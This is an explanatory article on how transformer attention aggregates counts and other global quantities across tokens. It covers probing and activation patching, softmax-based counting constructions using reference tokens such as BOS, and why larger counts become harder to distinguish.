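# How transformer attention aggregates object counts and other global quantities across tokens

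## Tokens, attention and the tools for looking inside

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and represents each one as a vector of numbers. Language models are transformers, and so are many of the models that classify or describe images. Some questions, such as how many objects a picture contains or how often a word occurs in a list, concern the whole input and can't be answered from any single token. Research on counting in transformers examines how the network combines information from many tokens into one number, and which tokens and layers hold that number before the model outputs it. Most of the evidence about these internal workings comes from small or open-weight models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

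### A scene with three objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Each shape is either a square that fills one cell or a bar three cells long. For an image with two squares and one bar, the correct answer is three. Where in the network could that count be stored?

The input does not state the number of objects. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into equal square cells and multiplies the pixel values of each cell by a learned matrix. This gives one vector per cell, called an image token. The paper then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, because the token would not otherwise record where its cell was. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 32 × 32 pixel cells gives 7 × 7 = 49 image tokens. The example scene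 then has 44 background tokens and five object tokens (two from the small squares, three from the bar), so a model that only tallied black cells would answer five.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the CLS token, which has no image content of its own. After the last layer, a classification head turns the CLS token's vector into logits, one score for each possible answer. Huang and Chang's model has ten logits, for the counts one to ten, and its answer is the count with the highest logit.

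The count is a global quantity. For input tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a quantity $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is global if no single token determines it, meaning that for every position there are two inputs with the same token at that position but different values of $f$. Other examples from the scene are the proportion of black cells (5 out of 49), the presence of a bar, and the majority, here whether small squares outnumber bars. Presence is slightly different because for some objects one token can show that the object is present, but showing that it is absent always depends on every cell. The count and the proportion do not determine each other. Five separate small squares cover as many cells as two small squares and a bar, but the count is five instead of three. Three small squares also give a count of three, but cover only 3 cells.

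The question of which functions a network can represent is older than transformers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on what particular architectures could and could not compute.

### How information moves between tokens

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

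A layer has two parts, a feed-forward layer and attention. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. It applies the same operation at every position separately, so at the input it can detect that a cell is black but has no access to neighboring cells. Attention connects positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, and that attention heads are the components that take information from other positions. If the CLS token ends up encoding a count of three, attention must have moved the information needed for that count there.

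Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention with three vectors per token, each a learned linear function of the token's current state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ scores how well token $j$ matches what position $i$ selects for. The softmax, the fraction on the right, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

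Suppose the CLS token's query scores 2 (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$) with each of the five object tokens, and 0 with the 44 background tokens and with itself. Each object token then gets a weight of about 0.090, and each of the others gets about 0.012. Together, the five object tokens supply 45% of the output and the other 45 tokens supply 55%. Because the weights always sum to one, the output is an average, not a sum, which makes counting harder.

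A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and adds all their outputs to the residual stream. Huang and Chang's model has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it moves information from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what information it moves. In the example scene, one natural route would use heads at different depths. An early head could mark the bar's three tokens as belonging together, and a later one could gather information about the objects at the CLS token. The architecture permits this route, but training won't necessarily find it.

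### Which tokens can carry the total

In a vision encoder, attention is usually bidirectional, so every token can attend to every other. After one layer, a background token in the opposite corner may contain information about the bar, and after enough layers any of the 50 tokens could hold the total.

Language models use causal attention, in which position $i$ attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The sum in the formula therefore runs over $j \le i$, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the list "apple, apple, apple", the vector at the first apple is the same whether the list has three items or thirty. The vector at the third apple can hold a running count of three,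 but it contains no information about whether the list ends there. Only a position after the end of the list can hold three as the total. Only the last position of the prompt has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and the model predicts the next word from there.

The order of the list and the question matters for the same reason. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) puts the question after the list in some of its prompts. The vectors at the items then cannot depend on the question, so whatever the model stores in them is stored before any request for a count.

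Many vision-language models (VLMs) combine the two kinds of attention. A vision encoder processes the image with bidirectional attention and passes image tokens to a language model that uses causal attention. The image token from the top left corner comes early in the language model's sequence, but it may already carry information about the whole picture.

### Probing: what is decodable

The architecture only narrows down where the count of three could be. To find where it is, researchers examine activations, the vectors a model computes on a particular input.

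A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. If it does well on new examples, the property can be decoded from those activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Huang and Chang made 100 images for each count from one to ten and used 75% of them for training and the rest for testing. From each image they took one object token, one background token and the CLS token. For each kind of token, they trained linear probes at every layer to predict the image's count, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. At the input, an object token is a black cell whatever the count, so if a probe beats guessing on object tokens deeper in the network, the probe is using information that attention brought in from other tokens.

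For a numerical target one can instead fit a regression $\hat f = W^{\top}a + b$, where $a$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ minimise the squared error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how such a probe can succeed with information that the network does not use. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight equals the covariance with the target divided by the activations' variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so a small accidental covariance yields a large weight. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, keeps the divisor from becoming tiny. In Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they probed for people's birth years. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, but changing the activation along its direction was no better than making no change at moving the model's answer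 to the intended decade.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, finding that many features a probe relies on can be read out but have little effect on the model's behaviour. A probe's failure to find a count doesn't prove that the count is absent either, because a linear probe can miss one that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

### Activation patching: what is used

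Activation patching intervenes in a model's computation by overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For the example scene, the experiment takes three runs and uses the image with two small squares and a bar as the source and the same image without the bar as the target.

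1. Run the model on the source image and save the vector at every token after every layer. The model answers three.
2. Run it on the target image and record the logits. The model answers two.
3. Run it on the target image again. At one chosen layer, replace the vectors at the chosen tokens with the source run's vectors from the same layer and positions, then let the remaining layers compute as usual.

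If the answer in the third run moves from two towards three, the copied vectors carry something that affects the count. Repeating the third run for each layer and each group of tokens shows where this happens.

Two results on the map are known in advance. The images differ only in the bar's three cells, so copying those three tokens at the input makes the target run identical to the source run, and the answer must be three. Copying only the CLS token after the last layer must also give three, because the classification head uses only that token. The experiment is informative at the layers in between, where the influence has to move from the bar's tokens to the CLS token.

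Huang and Chang copied the tokens of the added object, the CLS token, and the token of an object present in both images. Copying this last token at the input changes nothing, because both images have the same black cell in the same place. If copying it at a deeper layer changes the answer, the token must have picked up information about the rest of the image.

A vector copied at layer 8 contains everything that layers 1 to 7 added at that position. Patching therefore shows where the information is at that depth, but not where the network computed it.

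### Measuring the change

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "three" minus the logit for "two". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{target}}}{LD_{\text{source}}-LD_{\text{target}}}$$

A score of 0 means the copy had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the full effect. Suppose the difference is −4 in the target run and +6 in the source run. A copy that raises it to −1 scores 0.3, and one that raises it to +1 scores 0.5. If the experimenter only records whether the answer flips, the first copy appears to have no effect and the second appears to have the full effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for this reason, at least during the search for the relevant components.

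If the source image has five objects and the target has two, the difference between the logits for "five" and "two" also rises when the copy only damages the evidence for "two". The patched run may also produce "three" or "four", which the logit difference would not show. It is safer to record the answer as well as the difference.

Probabilities are easier to understand but distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, so they can hide components that work against the correct answer, as Zhang and Nanda found.

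Hasani and colleagues nevertheless build their Causal Influence score from probabilities. It averages the rise in the probability of the answer that a hypothesis predicts and the fall in the probability of the target run's answer. If a copy raises the probability of "three" from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowers that of "two" from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.6. The predicted answer need not be the source count, so the score is useful for testing hypotheses about running counts.

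Results also depend on the pair of inputs, because patching traces only what differs between them. Removing the bar changes the count from three to two, but it also changes the number of black cells from five to two, so a token that carried only the number of black cells could be mistaken for one that carries the count. Comparing an image of three small squares with an image of a single bar would avoid this confusion, since both have three black cells but their counts differ.

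Zhang and Nanda also advise against making the second input by adding random noise to the first, because noise can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Using an image with one fewer object as the second input avoids that problem.

### Restoring and corrupting

Copying can go in either direction between the clean image, which has three objects, and the corrupted image, which lacks the bar. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer three. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the answer at three. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two tests are not symmetric.

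Suppose that two tokens, A and B, both carry a sign of the bar, and that a later layer produces the answer three if either sign is present. If both tokens are corrupted, restoring either one brings back the three. Corrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the sign. An experimenter who only corrupted one token at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

If the later layer needs both signs, corrupting either token breaks the answer, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one does not fix it. An unchanged output therefore doesn't always mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, interprets it that way.

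Running both tests helps, but patching one site at a time still can't distinguish some mechanisms. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a site A whose output feeds a site B. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes; when the experimenter patches B, A keeps its original value. Other combinations of A and B are never tested, so two accounts of the mechanism can fit every single-site measurement but predict different results when both sites change independently. Kadu and colleagues propose patching both at once. In three language models of up to 9 billion parameters, this made the interaction they were looking for more than ten times as visible, in mean square, in 171 of 185 runs. If several object tokens share the information about a count, the experimenter has to patch them in groups as well as one by one.

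## How softmax attention can produce a count

In the example scene, the CLS token put 45% of its attention on the five object tokens. Softmax attention weights sum to one, so they are always proportions like this. A transformer can turn a proportion into a count only if the input contains something whose quantity does not change with the number of objects.

### Why writing the input twice changes nothing

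Take a sequence $S = x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the sequence $SS$, which is $S$ written twice. Suppose the model has no position embeddings and every token can attend to every other. For a token with query $q$, the attention output on $SS$ is

$$o(SS)=\frac{2\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)\,v_j}{2\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}=o(S)$$

Each term appears twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so the twos cancel. The feed-forward layer and the residual connection treat each position separately, so after the first layer both copies of a token in $SS$ have the same vector as that token in $S$. The second layer therefore also receives a sequence written twice, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer. The model gives the same answer for both inputs, although every count in $SS$ is twice the count in $S$. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan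 and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that such a model cannot count in inputs of varying length.

Doubling the list doesn't change proportions. In "apple, pear, apple" two thirds of the words are apples, and in the doubled list four sixths are. Dividing by the number of tokens also preserves comparisons between counts. If an image has $C_s$ squares and $C_b$ bars among $n$ tokens, then $C_s/n > C_b/n$ exactly when squares outnumber bars, whatever $n$ is. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, that such constructions very often store a count $C$ as $C/n$, or as $C/i$ at position $i$ under causal attention. A feed-forward layer can add and subtract these fractions directly because they have the same denominator.

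The argument still partly holds with causal attention. The last token of $SS$ computes the same average in the first layer as the last token of $S$. From the second layer on, the two inputs can differ, because tokens in the second copy have attended to more text than tokens in the first. Extra layers don't help when a list repeats a single word and the model has no position embeddings and no BOS token. Every position then averages identical vectors, so the third "apple" has the same vector as the thirtieth at every depth. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that a transformer with neither causal attention nor position encodings can't count its tokens. They also argue that causal attention and position encodings make counting harder to learn, because both make the model's vectors depend on word order, which is irrelevant to a count.

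Softmax attention averages over tokens because it normalises its weights to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares it with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and uses the rest as weights without normalising them. Joining a sequence to a copy of itself doubles the output of ReLU attention at the final position, because ReLU attention computes a weighted sum rather than an average.

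*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) reports an early training experiment that shows the same contrast. The researchers trained one-layer models on grids of up to 6 × 6 coloured cells to output, for each cell, how many cells had the same colour. If a cell attends only to the $c$ cells of its own colour, softmax gives each a weight of $1/c$, and the weighted sum is 1 for every $c$. The standard model got between 25% and 32% of the grids right. Without the softmax and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each token's vector), the model was correct on every grid tested, up to 100 × 100 cells. When the researchers restored layer normalisation in one place but not the softmax, accuracy on 6 × 6 grids stayed above 97%, which suggests that the softmax was the main cause of the failure on grids of the training sizes.

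Constructions and trained models show that softmax attention can count objects when it has a suitable quantity to compare them with. These results narrow the earlier conclusion of Ouellette and colleagues that the standard transformer architecture cannot learn to count in a way that generalises.

### An input with a fixed number of tokens

Huang and Chang's vision transformer always receives 50 tokens, of which 49 are image tokens and one is a CLS token. The duplication argument doesn't apply because the input is never twice as long, and multiplying a known fraction of the tokens by 50 gives their number.

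In the simplest head that uses this, all queries and keys are zero, so every score is 0 and every weight is 1/50. If one coordinate of the value vector is 1 for object tokens and 0 for all others, the head's output in that coordinate is $k/50$, where $k$ is the number of object tokens. In the example scene the output is 5/50 = 0.1, and a later layer only has to multiply by 50 to recover the count.

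The weights need not be equal. Suppose each object token gets $r$ times the weight of any other token. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, derive the share of attention that falls on the object tokens. For $k$ object tokens out of $N$, it is

$$A(k)=\frac{k\,r}{N+k(r-1)}$$

With $r=1$ this is $k/N$. With the scores from the example scene, $r=e^2\approx 7.4$ and $A(5)$ is again 45%. Since $N$ and $r$ are constants, each share belongs to exactly one $k$:

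$$k=\frac{N\,A}{r-A(r-1)}$$

A head that favours objects therefore loses no information in principle, although the shares for neighbouring large counts lie closer together.

### Counting objects instead of area

The number $k$ is the number of occupied cells, which is a measure of area. Uniform attention over the 50 tokens gives these outputs for five scenes:

| Scene | Object tokens | Output | Objects |
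|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Three squares | 3 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Two squares and a bar | 5 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Five squares | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Three bars | 9 | 0.18 | 3 |

Since different numbers of objects can give the same output, no later layer can recover the number from it alone.

The remedy is to make the value coordinate sum to 1 over each object's cells before the averaging. A square could have the value 1, and a bar's three cells could have either 1 at one end and 0 at the other two, or 1/3 each. Both schemes give the example scene a total of 3 and an output of 3/50 = 0.06.

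Marking requires earlier layers to compare neighbouring cells, because in Huang and Chang's images a square has the same pixels as a cell from a bar, and only their neighbours distinguish them. The model also needs position embeddings to tell which cells are neighbours, and the objects must not touch, because three squares in a row would look like a bar. Huang and Chang's model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images. Measuring area alone can't achieve this on images that mix the two shapes.

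Che and colleagues split counting into two problems. *Individuation* is forming one representation per object, and *aggregation* is combining those representations into a number. In one experiment they trained a small vision transformer on images of 1 to 10 black disks, each with a radius of 7 pixels, on a grid of 16-pixel cells. When every disk was centred in its own cell, a probe on the model's output was perfectly accurate at every count after one pass through the training data. Reaching that accuracy took nine passes with randomly placed disks and fourteen with disks centred on the edge between two cells.

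When the disks are centred, the count equals the number of occupied cells, which explains the quick learning. But all the disks are the same size, so the total black area is proportional to their number wherever they are. The eventual perfect scores therefore don't prove that the model learned to represent individual disks.

Che and colleagues' coloured polygons are a harder test because their sizes vary. A small vision transformer reached 77.9% accuracy on them. Adding convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring parts of the image, raised accuracy to 99.8%. In a separate comparison, the plain model did 17 percentage points worse on counts of 4 to 10 than on counts of 1 to 3. The filters reduced this gap to 0.1 points, while otherwise identical filters that covered only a single location reduced it to 12.9 points. The filters mainly help the model group an object's parts, so much of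 the small model's trouble with larger counts probably came from individuation.

### A reference token

Text varies in length, but a language model's input often starts with a BOS token, which occurs once however long the text is. An attention head can use this token as a reference for counting. Suppose the head gives equal scores to $n$ counted items and the reference token, and scores so low to everything else that the remaining weights are close to zero. The items together then receive about $n/(n+1)$ of the attention, and the reference token receives about $1/(n+1)$.

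| Items $n$ | Weight on the items | Weight on the reference token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

When a head attends equally to $n$ items and one reference token, such as BOS, the total weight $a$ on the items gives $n=a/(1-a)$. Doubling a list of three apples changes $a$ from 3/4 to 6/7, because there is still only one BOS token. The items and the reference token must have different value vectors, since otherwise the weighted average would be the same for every $n$. In a vision transformer, the CLS token can act as the reference by attending to itself as well as to the objects.

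A model can also compare a count with a particular number without calculating $n$. Yang and colleagues point out that uniform attention over a sequence with one special token can produce $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is now the number of ordinary tokens. Another head can produce $C/(n+1)$, where $C$ is the count of interest. The count is at least three exactly when $C/(n+1) \ge 3 \cdot 1/(n+1)$.

Yang and Chiang (2024) generalise this kind of comparison in *Counting Like Transformers*. They define a small formal language whose formulas count symbols, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. They prove that a softmax transformer with causal attention and a BOS token can evaluate any such formula at any input length, without position embeddings. The transformer represents a count $C(i)$ at position $i$ as $C(i)/(i+1)$. One of their formulas recognises the word "hello" partly by checking that the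 string has exactly five letters, which a model limited to proportions could not do.

### Reading the number from the weight

How much work remains after attention depends on the form of the answer. A classifier only needs the logit for the right count to be the highest. Let $x$ be the weight on the items, and let $m_k$ be the midpoint between its values for counts $k$ and $k+1$. If every logit is a straight line in $x$, and the lines satisfy

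$$\ell_{k+1}(x)-\ell_k(x)=x-m_k$$

then the line for $k+1$ overtakes the line for $k$ exactly at the midpoint. For the weights in the table, the answer changes from two to three at 0.708 and from three to four at 0.775. A single linear layer can do this, so a classification head like Huang and Chang's needs no separate step to undo the division.

A model that must output the count as a number has to compute the curve $a/(1-a)$. A feed-forward layer with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can only compute functions made of straight segments. Yang and colleagues give a construction that uses about one hidden unit per bend. For the ten counts in the table, nine segments joining the ten points are enough, and their construction uses ten hidden units.

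### A histogram of the whole input

The constructions so far count one kind of item, fixed in advance. A different task is to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is four. The relevant letter changes from one input to the next, so the model needs either the counts of all the letters or a way to select the letter to count.

Yehudai and colleagues obtain all the counts at once. They give each of the $m$ symbols in the vocabulary its own embedding vector, with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. These vectors are orthogonal, and they fit only if the embedding has at least $m$ dimensions. Uniform attention then returns the histogram of the sequence divided by its length. For the letters a, b, c and d in the example, it is

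$$h=\left(\tfrac49,\ \tfrac29,\ \tfrac29,\ \tfrac19\right)$$

The residual connection adds the embedding of the last token, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the first entry becomes 13/9. A feed-forward layer with one hidden unit per letter subtracts 1 from each entry and sets negative results to zero. None of the entries in $h$ exceeds 1, so only the letter that the residual connection has raised can remain positive:

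$$\left(\tfrac49,\ -\tfrac79,\ -\tfrac79,\ -\tfrac89\right)\ \longrightarrow\ \left(\tfrac49,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0\right)$$

The units add up to 4/9, and multiplying by the input length, nine, gives a count of four. This multiplication is needed because the histogram contains only proportions. When input length varies, the model also needs a reference token or position information.

### Attending only to matching tokens

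Yehudai and colleagues' second construction, CountAttend, selects the right letter with attention. It doesn't need a separate dimension for each symbol. It works as follows:

1. The last token gives a score of $T$ to every token identical to itself and a score of 0 to every other token.
2. If $c$ of the $n$ tokens match, including the last token, the softmax gives each of them the weight $w = e^T/(c\,e^T+n-c)$. For large $T$ this is close to $1/c$.
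3. A position embedding marks the last token, and one coordinate of the value vectors is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The attention output in this coordinate is $w$.
4. The feed-forward layer computes $1/w$, which is approximately $c$.

Without the marker in step 3, the matching tokens would all have the same value vector, so their average would not depend on $c$, which is the failure Ouellette and colleagues described. With the marker, the last token acts as the reference token because it occurs once and always matches itself.

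The size of $T$ matters. Dividing out the weight in step 2 gives

$$\frac1w=c+(n-c)\,e^{-T}$$

so every token that doesn't match adds a small error. In the example, four tokens match and five don't. With $T=2$ the result is 4.68, which rounds to five. With $T=5$ it is 4.03, which rounds to the correct four. Rounding works whenever $(n-c)\,e^{-T}$ is below one half, so $T$ has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

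The feed-forward layer requires more resources. It has to approximate the curve $1/w$ for weights between $1/n$ and 1 with straight segments, closely enough to distinguish all $n$ possible counts. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this takes a number of hidden units proportional to $n$. The layer needs this many units because it must produce the count as a number. If the model had a separate logit for each count, the output layer could determine the answer directly from $w$, but the number of logits would also grow with $n$.

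### Which constructions small models learn

A hand-built construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones or none. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) compares hand-built and trained weights on a task where the output at each position is the number of times that position's token appears in the sequence. For the input A, B, D, D, B, B, the output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 symbols. The models had one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, with no causal mask or position embeddings, and predicted each count as one of a set of classes.

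The researchers distinguish two strategies. In *relation-based counting*, attention compares tokens with one another and puts the count along a single direction of the vector, so one hidden unit can read it. In *inventory-based counting*, the feed-forward layer has a hidden unit for every symbol in the alphabet and uses the one that belongs to the current token. This is the histogram construction, and with 32 symbols it takes 32 units. For embeddings with at least 32 dimensions, Behrens and colleagues built exact solutions with these hidden widths:

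| Attention | Softmax | BOS token | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | No | No | 1 |
| Dot product | No | Yes | 1 |
| Dot product | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Dot product | Yes | No | 32 |
| Fixed weights, whatever the tokens | With or without | No | 32 |

The solution with softmax and BOS shows how one unit can be enough. The 32 symbols have orthogonal embeddings of length one, and the BOS embedding is their sum. A token then has a score of 1 with the BOS token and with every copy of itself, and a score of 0 with every other symbol. If the token occurs $k$ times among ten, the weight on BOS is

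$$\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e+10-k}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. This is 0.188 for one occurrence, 0.152 for three and 0.128 for five. The weight depends on $k$ and not on which symbol the token is, so a single hidden unit aligned with the BOS embedding works for the whole alphabet.

Without the BOS token, softmax attention has no single direction that encodes the count for every symbol. A hidden unit measures how far the vector extends along one direction. For one unit to serve all 32 symbols, every token would have to contain that direction, for example as the same vector $u$ added to every embedding. But the attention weights sum to one, so the average of the tokens contains exactly one $u$ whatever the counts are. The share of attention on matching tokens does vary with $k$, but it lies along the current symbol's embedding, which is a different direction for each symbol. The feed-forward layer therefore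 needs 32 units to check 32 directions, even though every sequence has a known length of ten tokens.

The trained models behaved largely as the constructions predict. Dot-product attention with softmax and no BOS token came close to 100% accuracy only when both the embedding dimension and the hidden width reached about 32. Without softmax, the same kind of attention did about as well with one hidden unit as a model with BOS. The models with and without softmax differ only in the normalisation, so this is good evidence that the normalisation causes the failure.

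Behrens and colleagues also examined a trained model with softmax, a BOS token and two hidden units, which reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention weight on BOS varied with the number of times a token occurred. When they fed the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of embeddings, changing the share of BOS in the mixture changed the predicted count. The model thus computed the count from the share of BOS, as the hand-built solution does, though with different weights. When a model had enough hidden units for both strategies, the researchers could not determine which one it used, or whether it combined them.

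### Counting within marked regions

*Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that also requires the model to select where to count. The input is 512 tokens, mostly zeros and ones, in which square brackets mark four separate regions. The model has to output the number of ones in each region. It has one encoder layer, which processes the sequence, and one decoder layer, which attends to the encoder's output with one query per region. Each layer has a single attention head. The researchers left the feed-forward part out of the decoder to make the circuit easier to read.

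The best model used causal attention, a BOS token and no position embeddings. Its encoder labels each 1-token by region. The token attends only to the brackets before it and averages them. In the third region, for example, three opening brackets and two closing ones come before the token, so opening brackets make up 3/5 of the average. The shares for the four regions are 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, and between regions the share is always 1/2. Attention's tendency to return proportions is useful here because the proportion identifies the region. The labels depend on which brackets came earlier, which helps explain why models without causal attention performed very poorly.

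In the decoder, the query for a region attends to the 1-tokens with the matching label and to the BOS token. Let $u_k$ be what a 1-token contributes to the logit for the answer $k$, let $b_k$ be what the BOS token contributes, and let $r$ be the weight of a 1-token relative to BOS. With $n$ ones in the region, the logit is

$$\ell_k(n)=\frac{n\,r\,u_k+b_k}{n\,r+1}$$

Golkar and colleagues plotted both contributions across the possible answers and found that one curve rises while the other falls. As the number of ones increases, the rising curve dominates more and the peak of the combined curve moves to a higher answer. Their formula closely matched the model's probabilities. The denominator is the same for every answer, so the numerator alone determines which answer has the highest logit. For each $k$, the numerator is a straight line in $n$, as in a classifier with one line per answer. The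 denominator also grows with $n$ and pulls the logits closer together, which fits the researchers' observation that the model spreads its probability over more answers as the count rises.

The BOS token works as a bias term, a contribution that doesn't depend on the input. If the decoder attended only to the 1-tokens, their weights would sum to one, so the output would be the same for every $n$.

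Models can also use other tokens for this purpose. Golkar and colleagues sketch a proof that the region's own opening bracket could serve, since each region has exactly one. Their most accurate model without a BOS token instead used all the closing brackets in the sequence, which is a less general solution. Training sequences always had four closing brackets, so these worked as well as BOS. With three regions, however, the ratio of ones to closing brackets rises by a third, so a decoder that had learned to expect four brackets would count twelve ones as sixteen. In the tests, the model's accuracy fell to chance on sequences with three regions but held up on shorter sequences.

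Other models used the zeros as the reference. About half of the tokens are zeros, so a 512-token sequence has 256 of them, give or take about eleven. That number is nearly constant in training, but a 300-token sequence has only about 150 zeros, and the same decoder would read twelve ones as about twenty. These models failed on shorter sequences but coped with sequences that had fewer regions. The best model with a BOS token remained accurate in both tests. All three kinds of model had performed well on the original 512-token sequences with four regions, so their accuracy there did not show which token they used as the reference.

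## Why larger counts and larger vocabularies are harder

When an attention head compares counted items with one reference token, every count has its own attention weight, but the weights lie closer together as the counts grow. The weight on $n$ items is $n/(n+1)$, so one more item raises it by

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

The steps between counts are compressed as the count grows. The step from one item to two is about 0.167, while the step from ten to eleven is about 0.0076, which is 22 times smaller.

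### Noise and rounding

Suppose the rest of the network disturbs the weight by up to 0.01 in either direction. Two neighbouring counts then stay distinct only if their weights differ by more than 0.02. The weights for five and six differ by 0.024, so they stay distinct, but those for six and seven differ by 0.018, so they can overlap. A later layer can rescale the weights to make the steps between counts equal, but this multiplies the noise by the same factor, roughly $(n+1)^2$.

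A head can do better at larger counts by giving the reference token more weight. If the reference token gets $w$ times the weight of one item, the $n$ items together receive $n/(n+w)$ of the attention.

| Counts | Step with $w=1$ | Step with $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.0076 | 0.024 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.0022 | 0.011 |

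With the same noise, the head with $w=10$ can distinguish counts up to twelve, twice the limit of the head with $w=1$, but it separates one from two less clearly. The best setting for counts near $n$ is $w\approx n$, which gives a step of about $1/(4n)$. Adjusting $w$ therefore slows the compression but doesn't remove it, and no single setting is best for all counts.

When attention is uniform over an input of fixed length, each additional object token raises the output by the same amount, so larger counts are not compressed. That amount is one divided by the input length, which is 0.02 for 50 tokens and 0.001 for 1,000.

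Rounding also makes larger counts harder to distinguish. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so the item weights for 18 and 19 items (18/19 and 19/20) round to the same value. The weight on the reference token, $1/(n+1)$, stays distinct for larger counts because bf16 numbers are closer together near zero. The first two counts for which it rounds to the same value are 189 and 190. That advantage disappears if the model adds the small weight to a larger number in the residual stream before reading it.

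### How the last token loses information

Barbero and colleagues prove a related result for whole language models. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the effect of position fades with distance, the final vectors at the last token become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, which they call representational collapse. At some length the difference falls below the precision of the number format, and the model must give both sequences the same answer.

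One experiment asked Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, how many 1s a sequence contained. When the sequence was all 1s and about 50 digits long, adding another 1 changed the final vectors by an amount near machine precision. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly as the sequence grew. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart, so input length was not the only cause of the shrinking difference.

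Barbero and colleagues also describe *over-squashing*, in which information from many tokens has to pass through limited routes to the last position. In a causal model with two attention layers and five tokens, information from the first token can reach the final output through any of five intermediate positions. Information from the fifth token has only one route, through its own position. With three layers, the first token has 15 routes and the fifth still has one. The researchers bound an input token's influence by a sum over its routes, each weighted by the attention along it.

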